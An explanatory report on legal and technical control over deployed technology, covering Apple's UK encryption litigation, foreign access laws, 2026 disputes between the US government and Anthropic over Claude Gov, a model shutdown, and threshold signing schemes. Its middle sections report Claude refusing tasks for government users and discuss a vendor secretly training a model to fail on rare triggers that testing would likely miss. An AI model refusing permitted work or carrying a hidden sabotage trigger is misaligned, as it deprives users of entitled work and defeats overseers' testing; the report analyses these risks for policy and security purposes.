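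The Home Office still would not say whether any notice existed. On 5 February 2026, the ICO, the regulator that handles freedom of information complaints, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny to a member of the public whether there was one. On 4 August, Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own claim before the tribunal, announced that Apple had made a second complaint about the Home Secretary's powers.

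The tribunal heard arguments about secrecy in September 2026. The hearing had a public part, a private part that excluded the campaign groups, and a closed part that also excluded Apple (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). A lawyer appointed by the tribunal presented arguments for the absent parties. The Home Secretary said that confirming the notice would damage national security. Apple and the groups replied that everyone already knew about it.

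The judges sided with Apple and the groups. Their judgment of 19 November publicly confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, but did not decide whether the notice was lawful, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that the notice remains in force, Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in the UK, and a final hearing is likely in 2027.

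Apple has spent more than a year and a half in litigation, and most of the contested rulings have been about what the public may know. A company with less money, or one whose notice had not leaked, might never have reached this stage of the case. Secrecy also prevents users from judging whether a company has complied, because the company would have to give the same answer whether or not it had received a notice.

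### Australia's Act and Canada's bills

Australia passed its law, usually called the Assistance and Access Act, in December 2018. It gives agencies three ways to seek a company's help. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it can already give. A technical capability notice, which has the same name as the British power, requires a company to build a new capability. The Attorney-General issues it with the approval of the communications minister. The listed forms of help include installing software and modifying a service. The police or intelligence agency still needs a warrant for any search that would normally require one.

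The act forbids any notice that would make a company introduce a "systemic weakness", defined as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into devices connected with a particular person. But the act also prohibits help that would create a material risk of an unauthorised person accessing someone else's secure information.

Under the Australian act, the disagreement between Perino and Neuenschwander could have decided the San Bernardino case. The law may allow a file signed for one phone if it affects only that phone, since that is a selective weakness, but it forbids the file if creating it makes other phones much easier to attack. The act gives little guidance on how to measure that risk. Apple would have had another defence, because a capability notice cannot require a company to build a new way of removing protections such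 as encryption and authentication. The government could have replied that Apple was already able to sign a weakened version of its software, so an assistance notice would be enough.

Revealing a notice without permission is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, although a company may publish how many notices it receives. A company can ask for a technical expert and a former judge to assess a proposed capability notice, and the Attorney-General must consider their report but need not follow it. The company can also challenge a notice in court, though on fewer grounds than for most government decisions. In 2020 James Renwick, the official who reviewed Australia's national security laws, recommended that an independent body approve compulsory notices instead of ministers and agencies. Published figures for the law's first years list voluntary requests but no capability notices. Companies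 may have cooperated willingly, or they may have agreed because they knew an order could follow.

Canada's government proposed similar powers in June 2025 in Bill C-2, a wide-ranging bill on border security. The bill would have let ministers require providers of electronic services to build and maintain ways for authorised officials to obtain information. A provider would not have had to comply if doing so meant introducing a "systemic vulnerability", but the bill left much of that term's meaning to later regulations. After criticism of these powers, the government moved other parts of C-2 into a new bill in October. It returned to lawful access, the Canadian term for such powers, in separate legislation in 2026.

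| Law | What an order can require | Secrecy | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act | Help with carrying out a warrant; whether this includes writing and signing software is undecided | Not automatic, but a court can seal the case | Ask the court to cancel the order, then appeal |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Maintaining the ability to assist surveillance, including by removing the company's own protection | The company needs permission to reveal a notice | Ministerial review, then the tribunal |
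| Australia's Assistance and Access Act | Existing help or a new capability, without a systemic weakness | Revealing a notice without permission is a crime | Expert assessment of a capability notice, then limited court review |
| Canada's Bill C-2, as proposed in 2025 | Building and maintaining access for officials, without a systemic vulnerability | The company could not reveal a ministerial order | Court review |

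These laws can also conflict. On the assumed facts of the first Apple case, one country's order covered users worldwide. A company that keeps its whole signing key in one country gives that country's government the most direct way to compel a signature. Splitting the key among holders in several countries could force a government to seek help abroad, but the company would still face pressure wherever it has staff or sales.

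### Whether one order would lead to thousands

Apple's most practical objection in 2016 was that signing weakened software would become routine. James Comey, then FBI director, told Congress that he would "of course" return to court in later cases. The Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, spoke of thousands of phones. Susan Landau, a computer security researcher, warned that "routinization" would make it easier for a sophisticated enemy to obtain the software.

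The signing key is already in daily use, because Apple's installation server signs an approval for every iPhone that updates. But Apple's staff seldom decide which versions the server may approve, and they normally choose versions meant for the public. Repeated orders would require them to regularly approve deliberately weakened versions at the request of outsiders. A thousand orders a year would mean about four every working day.

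The chance of a serious mistake grows with the number of orders. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each order carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake such as a signature for the wrong phone or a theft of the software. With a thousand orders a year, the chance of at least one such mistake that year is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. This assumes that the risk per order stays the same, but a permanent team with an HSM, two-person approval and good records might make fewer mistakes than engineers working under pressure on a single case. However, it would also give an intruder a permanent target, with staff who are used to approving weakened software.

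The government thought Apple could manage such a system. Apple had handled about 27,000 requests for information about devices in the first half of 2015 and already guarded its source code and signing key. But retrieving customer records is much less dangerous, and companies have made mistakes even there. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency police requests. A forged court order is easier to detect because the company can check with the court, but secret orders from many agencies and countries would make checking harder.

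The government was right that the signed file would not be a master key. Device-specific signing would limit the damage if a hacker stole the software. The FBI also needed physical possession of Farook's phone, which ruled out mass surveillance by this method. But device-specific signing fails to protect other phones if someone can get more signatures, through a forged order, a dishonest employee or a government that doesn't respect legal limits.

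Device-specific signing also makes abuse harder to notice. When Apple releases an altered version to everyone, researchers can compare copies and find the change. A version signed for one phone may never reach anyone who would examine it. This matters much more when a secret order forces a company to send an altered update over the internet to someone still using the phone than when the FBI holds a dead suspect's phone and the case is public. Such an update would be easier to detect if phones accepted only releases listed in a public log.

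A company can also change its devices so that its signature alone is no longer enough to run new software. For example, a phone could refuse to run new software with access to the owner's data until someone enters the passcode. Software that Apple signed for the FBI then couldn't help guess the passcode. The government told the court in 2016 that Apple was reportedly already redesigning the iPhone to make similar orders impossible to carry out.

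Britain has since made this response harder. Amendments passed in 2024 let the Home Secretary require a company to give notice before making changes that would reduce the authorities' access to data. While a disputed capability notice is under review, the company must not make changes that would reduce its existing ability to help the authorities. A government with these powers can delay a security improvement without ordering anyone to sign altered software.

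## Disputes over control of deployed AI models

The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts only Apple's signature. In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic had two disputes over AI models that customers were already using, and neither appears to have involved a signing key. One concerned updates to a model that the military uses on its own systems, and the other concerned access to models that Anthropic serves itself. The same three powers were at stake. Officials feared that Anthropic would block or alter a model during a war, and they threatened to compel the company to supply it on their terms. In June, two of Anthropic's models were shut down worldwide after the government issued a directive on them.

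### Two limits on military use

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement in detail.

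Anthropic limits how people use Claude by shaping the model's behavior in training, monitoring its use, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring program only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot interrupt the model. The usage policy is only a contract term. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see what the department does with the model. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

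In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

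### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence. Lin later counted this alternative against the government, because using the act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

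Anthropic refused and Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether the act could have overridden the company's terms. The burden of such an order would have depended on whether the contract or the model's training prevented the use. Removing a contract term takes no engineering, and Anthropic could neither see nor stop a forbidden use of Claude Gov. But if the model declined a task because of its training, Anthropic's staff might have had to train a different model. That demand would resemble the FBI's attempt to make Apple write special software under the All Writs Act. An unwilling company could also do the work badly, and the department would need its own good tests to detect this.

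The announcements of 27 February still included some compulsion. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. But Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that period. Amodei had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

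### How a new model reaches the department

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases and back doors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

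Two Anthropic executives answered that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, which would mean it has no back door or remote kill switch. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches a program. Anthropic instead has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

Anthropic hands each new model to the department or to one of its main contractors. The department and outside cloud companies test the model's security and evaluate its answers. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with reference results and people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise this evaluation and only responds to feedback and requests. The department decides whether and when to put the model into operation. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot read the prompts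 that military users type.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in another declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version by secretly training it to fail or misbehave in ways the department would not detect.

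Anthropic could therefore neither block nor alter the copy in service. It could withhold a successor, but it could alter one only if the change passed the department's tests. A signature on the weights would not settle the argument about poisoning, because Anthropic could sign a poisoned model too.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The California case concerned the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, and the announcements of 27 February. The case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

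Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

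| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Whether motive matters | Yes; the law targets covert, hostile acts | No; the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its reason |
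| Anthropic's control of the model | None after delivery, and the department tests each new model | Enough, through training and possible updates |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
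| Result | Ruling against the designation and the wider bans | Exclusion from defence systems and contract work stands |

The differences in wording explain much of the split. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. He read "manipulate" as not implying a bad motive. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. "Push" is misleading, because in the process Lin described, the department tests and approves a new model before using it.

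The majority also relied on past incidents. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas noted that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. He concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

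Lin gave a milder account of what appear to be the same incidents. The refusals she examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned the use of Claude, but the government identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection. On her account, the incidents show that Claude can refuse a government user, but not that Anthropic had used training to enforce its two remaining limits on the military.

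The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the difference in statutes can't explain that disagreement. Lin relied on officials' attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and on the repeated references in Michael's memo to the company's statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the government acted because the company refused the contract term. On procedure, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

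Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a national security threat.

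On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month. Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the exclusion under the 2018 act, so the department can keep enforcing it while the case continues.

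### Whether a vendor's power is a risk whatever its intent

The government's best argument is that a commander needs to know what a system will do before relying on it, which is true even if Anthropic is not hostile. If the system fails to act because its maker has moral objections, as many people can die as in a failure caused by an enemy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. During an attack, waiting for an answer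 could do as much harm as a refusal.

Testing reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. Testers can try only a small share of the prompts that users might type. If a model failed on one prompt in 100,000, its chance of passing a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would be 0.99999^10,000, or about 90 percent. A vendor that planted the fault deliberately could make the trigger even rarer.

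The power to withhold newer models also matters more as time passes, because a delivered copy keeps working but falls behind them. A department that has built its procedures around Claude would find it expensive to switch if Anthropic stopped delivering successors, and Anthropic could use that as leverage in later negotiations.

Anthropic's side can accept all of this and still object to the designation, because it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. A company that accepted all lawful uses could also plant a rare fault, and the test in the example would be just as likely to miss it. Lin added that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates. Anthropic differed in having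 stated its objections openly, which a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to do.

The government also did not show Lin that the tests would miss a fault planted by Anthropic, and it did not claim that its audit of the company's existing technology had found any wrongdoing. Michael's own conduct made his warning less convincing. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

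The department could also have taken less drastic measures, such as continuing to use a model it had already tested, refusing new ones, or no longer buying from Anthropic. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that anyone had seriously considered them. The government replied that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo and that existing rules restrict subcontracting with excluded companies.

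The government's argument is a strong reason not to depend on a single AI supplier, but a weaker reason to exclude one company, since any model that somebody else trained carries the same risk. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training. The case for excluding one company therefore depends largely on whether a buyer that can't fully check any vendor's model should worry more about a vendor that announces its limits or one that says it has none.

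### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a directive on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A worldwide shutdown followed and lasted until 30 June.

A company that serves a model centrally can shut it off without a signing key, because the weights stay on servers that it owns or rents. A user's computer sends a prompt and proof of an account, and the server runs the model and returns the answer. The company can block access by disabling accounts, rejecting requests that name the model, or stopping the program that runs it. Users have no copy to run themselves, so refusing requests cuts them all off at once, whereas phones already running an old version of iOS keep working after Apple stops signing it.

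An operator can also block selected customers or countries if it knows who and where its users are. This is hard to know because people can route their traffic through other countries, and businesses can build the model into products for their own customers. If an operator can't reliably identify the users a government order covers, the safest way to obey is to switch the model off for everyone. An order from one government can then affect users in countries where that government has no authority.

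Customers and intermediaries can also block a central service without the provider's cooperation. After Trump's announcement in February, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, said it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. Replacing software that an organisation has built into its work takes longer than blocking a website. The Department of War gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

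### Central service, customer copies and open weights

Where the weights are stored, and who runs them, largely determines which powers the developer keeps.

| Deployment | Block | Alter | Compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central service | The operator or its cloud host can stop it for everyone | The operator can change the weights or serving code without asking users | A government can order changes from the operator, which can move all users to a new version |
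| Copy held by the customer | The customer can stop it; the vendor can only withhold the next model | Whoever runs the copy can change prompts and filters; the vendor can only offer a new model | A government can try to make the vendor supply a model, but the vendor can't force the customer to install it |
| Open weights | Publishers and hubs can stop their own downloads but not existing copies | Each user can change their own copy | A government can put pressure on the publisher, but the publisher can't update existing copies |

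Operators have the most power over a model when they run it as a central service, which is also where users have the least evidence of how that power is used. In 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt reached the public without anyone installing anything. Users noticed because the answers were bizarre. A subtler change could have lasted much longer, since users had no attestation of what the server was running.

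When the customer holds a copy of the model, the vendor loses most of its power over it at delivery. How much control the customer gains depends on who operates the machines. A contractor or cloud company that runs them can switch the model off or change its prompts, even though the developer cannot. The vendor could also retain the ability to block use by delivering a model that must contact a licence server before it starts. Lin found that Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov.

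Open weights give users the strongest protection against withdrawal. If the Fable 5 weights had been public, people with a copy and enough computing power could have kept using the model in June. But the publisher of an open model also can't stop its misuse. A government could still forbid people to use the model. The exclusion under the 2018 act, which covers contractors' use of Anthropic's products in defence work, puts their contracts at risk instead of disabling the software. Companies that obey the law or fear an audit would comply with a similar ban on an open model, but officials would struggle to find private copies.

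The concern about training that persuaded the D.C. Circuit applies to all three arrangements, because a developer could hide a fault in a model before serving it, delivering it to one customer or publishing it. Open weights let independent researchers examine and retrain the model, which makes them more likely to find or remove the fault but does not guarantee that they will.

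## Splitting signing power among several parties

Unilateral signing is the ability of one party to produce an accepted signature without anyone else's consent. Apple had this ability in 2016, when it could have signed special software for the FBI without asking any other company. A key's owner can try to prevent unilateral signing by dividing the power to sign among n holders, so that any k of them have to cooperate to produce a signature.

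Signing power is commonly split in three ways. In a threshold signature, the holders each hold a share of one key and jointly produce one ordinary-looking signature. Under a multi-signature policy, each holder has a separate key, and the verifier counts the signatures. A hardware security module (HSM) can also keep the whole key and sign after k people approve, but this leaves a way for one party to sign alone.

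### Sharing a secret number

Threshold signatures build on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. His method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose a dealer wants to divide the secret number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, so the secret is f(0). All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 is kept. Person 1 receives f(1) = 10, person 2 receives 2 (the remainder of f(2) = 13), and person 3 receives 5 (the remainder of f(3) = 16).

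Any two people can calculate f(0) by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which two people take part.

| People | Weights | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 10 | 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 and 5 | 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 3 × 2 + 9 × 5 = 51 | 7 |

A person with only one share learns nothing about the secret. Person 1's share of 10 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all 11 possible secrets. To require three people instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

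Secret sharing works well for a backup that people rarely open. It is riskier for daily signing, because whoever recombines the shares has the whole key for a moment and can copy it.

### How FROST signs without assembling the key

FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold) lets holders of key shares sign without ever combining them. It produces Schnorr signatures, which are widely used. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify it in *RFC 9591*, which the Internet Research Task Force published for information rather than as a standard.

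A toy Schnorr signature can reuse the secret key 7. The public values are powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps, so their exponents follow the same arithmetic modulo 11 as the shares. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. A person signing alone picks a random one-time number r, called a nonce, and calculates R = 2^r. They then hash R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The signature consists of R and z = r + 7c, and the verifier checks that 2^z = R × 13^c.

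Because z is a sum and the key, 7, is a weighted sum of the shares, each holder can calculate one part of z separately.

1. **Key generation.** Each holder receives a share of the private key, and everyone learns the group's public key.
2. **Nonce commitments.** Each holder who takes part picks two random nonces and sends a coordinator the matching public values, called commitments.
3. **Partial signatures.** The coordinator sends every participant the message and the full list of commitments. Each participant checks the message, merges the two nonces into one number, and adds weight × share × challenge.
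4. **Combination.** The coordinator adds up the partial signatures to get z, calculates R from the commitments, and checks the finished signature before releasing it.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 sign, with merged nonces of 5 and 3 and a challenge of 6. R is 2^5 × 2^3 = 256, which leaves 3 after division by 23. The holders' results are reduced by dividing by 11 instead. Holder 1 calculates 5 + 2 × 10 × 6 = 125, which leaves 4, and holder 2 calculates 3 + 10 × 2 × 6 = 123, which leaves 2. The coordinator adds these to get z = 6. The signature passes because 2^6 and 3 × 13^6 both leave 18 after division by 23. Someone with the whole key, 7, and a nonce of 8 would get the same z, because 8 + 7 × 6 = 50 also leaves 6 after division by 11. The verifier can't tell that two people signed, so its software doesn't have to change.

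The second nonce prevents a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. Before merging the nonces, each holder multiplies the second one by a hash of the message, the public key, the list of commitments and the holder's own identifier. This ties the partial signature to one message and one group of signers, so an attacker can't reuse it elsewhere. Holders must delete their nonces after one use, because someone who collects several partial signatures made with the same nonces can calculate the holder's share.

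Key generation is outside the specification, but it determines whether anyone ever has the whole key. An appendix describes a trusted dealer who creates the key, hands out the shares and is supposed to delete everything afterwards. A dealer who keeps a copy can sign alone from then on. Holders can avoid using a dealer if each chooses a random line and sends every other holder a different point on it. If three holders choose 2 + x, 9 + 5x and 7 + 8x, the lines add up to 7 + 3x modulo 11. Holder 1's values at x = 1 are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to a share of 10. The key is 7, which nobody knows unless holders pool their information.

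According to Connolly and colleagues, a dishonest coordinator working with k − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature, but they can prevent one. If a chosen signer refuses to answer, that attempt fails and the coordinator has to try again with a different group. The coordinator can identify a holder who sends a wrong partial signature, but the protocol cannot detect one who sends nothing, so the surrounding software needs a time limit. The coordinator can also refuse to work, though holders can do without a coordinator by sending their messages to each other.

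Splitting the key does not help if the holders sign whatever they receive. The specification recommends that participants check each message so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". For ordinary software, each holder could build the program on a separate machine and compare its hash with the one in the request. This check would have exposed the altered SolarWinds release. Model weights are harder to check, because few holders could afford to repeat the training and a second run would rarely give identical numbers. Holders can check only that the hash matches that of the file the training team recorded and tested.

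The signing method must also produce signatures that existing verifiers accept. FROST can produce signatures that standard Ed25519 software accepts, but Windows PC firmware uses RSA. Holders can split an RSA key too. In the toy RSA example with N = 33 and d = 7, they could split d into 3 and 4. For a hash of 4, one holder would calculate 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33, and the other would calculate 4^4 = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying these remainders gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature as before. This version needs every holder to take part, but more elaborate versions work with any k of n holders.

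### Threshold signatures, multi-signature policies and HSMs

In *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, Porechna (2026) compares ways of requiring several approvals. She asks whether an unchanged verifier accepts the result, whether any one party could sign alone, and whether the signature method can change without replacing the system that splits signing power.

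| | Threshold signature | Multi-signature policy | HSM that signs after k approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | One ordinary signature | Separate signatures from k listed keys | One ordinary signature |
| Where a key that can sign alone exists | Nowhere, if the holders generate it jointly | Nowhere, if k is at least 2 | Inside the HSM |
| Whether the result shows who signed | No | Yes | No, though the HSM may log the approvals |
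| What changes with a new signature method | The shares and the signing protocol | Each holder's key and the verifier's software | The HSM's key and signing code |

An HSM that waits for k approvals still contains everything needed to make a signature, and its software merely checks for the approvals first. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software, or an administrator who can change the rule, can make the HSM sign without any approvals. Porechna notes that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks through the commands that HSMs accept. Putting the approval rule inside the HSM protects the rule from an intruder on an outside server, but not from someone who compromises the HSM itself.

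The DNS root key has this weakness because its volunteers' cards activate a device that holds the complete key. An HSM with an approval rule still suits an organisation that trusts its administrators and mainly wants to stop one employee from approving a release alone. It is much less useful to outsiders who want assurance that the organisation cannot sign without them.

A multi-signature policy has no shared key to steal, and the signatures show which holders approved a bad release. However, the verifier must be able to count signatures. If the code in a phone's Boot ROM expects one signature, the manufacturer can't later change it to require three. Safe, software for controlling cryptocurrency accounts, applies such a policy in a program that checks the owners' approvals. Porechna warns that the protection fails if an extra module or an administrative route can bypass the count.

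Porechna found no design that met all three of her criteria, though she does not claim that one is impossible. She works for a company, EternaX Labs, and her comparison includes her own design, which combines ordinary signatures with a separate shared approval. Her examples come mostly from cryptocurrency, but the reasoning about HSMs also applies to software because it depends only on where the complete key is.

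### What post-quantum signatures change

A powerful enough quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones for both RSA and Schnorr signatures, so FROST would not protect against anyone who had one. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, each designed for a single signer. Porechna notes that a US executive order of June 2026 set deadlines for federal agencies to move to post-quantum methods.

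ML-DSA's security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The signer calculates a candidate signature and, if it would leak information about the key, discards it and tries again. Holders who share an ML-DSA key have to decide together whether to discard each candidate, without revealing the ones they reject. Researchers have designed threshold protocols that do this, and Porechna cites two from a 2026 security conference.

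SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which makes its keys much harder to share. In the toy example, a weighted sum of the shares 10 and 2 gives the secret 7, and the Schnorr equation preserves that sum. SLH-DSA hashes a secret seed to produce its signing values, and no weighted sum of the hashes of 10 and 2 gives the hash of 7. The holders could use general methods for calculating jointly on secret data, but these can be too slow to be practical for hashes. Porechna's survey of public work up to August 2026 found no complete purpose-built protocol for sharing an SLH-DSA key without a trusted dealer.

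PRAWNS, another proposal, takes a different approach to hash-based signatures, but its designers have published only a preview and have not solved joint key generation. It also requires more than (n + f)/2 signers, where n is the number of holders and f is the number who are dishonest. With five holders, one or two of them dishonest, at least four must sign, so any two could block a signature by refusing.

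Switching to post-quantum keys is easier under a multi-signature policy because each holder can replace a key separately. But the new keys give no protection until enough holders have switched. If a policy requires 3 of 5 signatures and two holders have new keys, a quantum attacker can forge the other three holders' signatures. Once a third holder has switched, only two old keys remain, so the attacker also needs a signature from a new key. A policy can provide the same protection earlier by requiring that at least one of the three signatures be post-quantum.

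Sigstore, the service that many publishers use to sign software and models, has begun preparing for such changes. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a central list of permitted algorithms and a setting that controls which of them each deployment's servers accept. In *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore*, Conner (2026) compares ways of adding post-quantum signatures to Sigstore's certificates and log, and points out that software signatures may have to remain verifiable for decades. A configurable algorithm greatly helps a publisher who signs alone, but holders who share a key would still need a new protocol and new shares.

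### The Update Framework and Sigstore's five key holders

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software through a multi-signature policy. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) explains that TUF divides signing among four roles and that a device has to receive the root role's public keys separately, for example at the factory. The specification requires each role to support several keys and a signature threshold, except for minimally trusted roles designed for a single key.

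Sigstore distributes its trust anchors through TUF. Sigstore's *root-signing* gives the arrangement after a change of key holders in July 2022.

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that every role may use | 3 of 5 | YubiKeys, small security devices that the holders keep |
| Targets | The sizes and hashes of trusted files | 3 of 5 | The same YubiKeys |
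| Snapshot | The current version of each metadata file | 1 of 1 | Google Cloud |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest | 1 of 1 | Google Cloud |

The trusted files include the certificate of Sigstore's certificate authority and the public keys of its logs. Three holders acting together could therefore replace the authority with one that issues false certificates for any publisher, and users would accept them. This could affect many people, because between May 2024 and January 2025 the package services PyPI, Maven Central and Homebrew all adopted signed statements made through Sigstore, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*.

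The snapshot and timestamp roles each need only one signature, and neither can approve a new file. An intruder who controlled both could keep serving old metadata under fresh timestamps, which would hide the replacement of a stolen key. The intruder could also stop signing. The snapshot and timestamp each expire after two weeks, and software that enforces the expiry dates would then reject all the metadata. Anyone who controls the automated GitHub job that renews the signatures could do both of these things. Requiring three of five signatures limits who can alter Sigstore's trust anchors, but one party can still block updates until three holders sign a new root naming replacement keys.

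The short expiry is still worthwhile, because without it an attacker could show a user a year-old list indefinitely. It means keeping those keys online, since nobody would ask five volunteers to sign every fortnight. Sigstore asks its key holders only to be available for two or three scheduled signings a year, plus unexpected ones, and to review each change before signing it.

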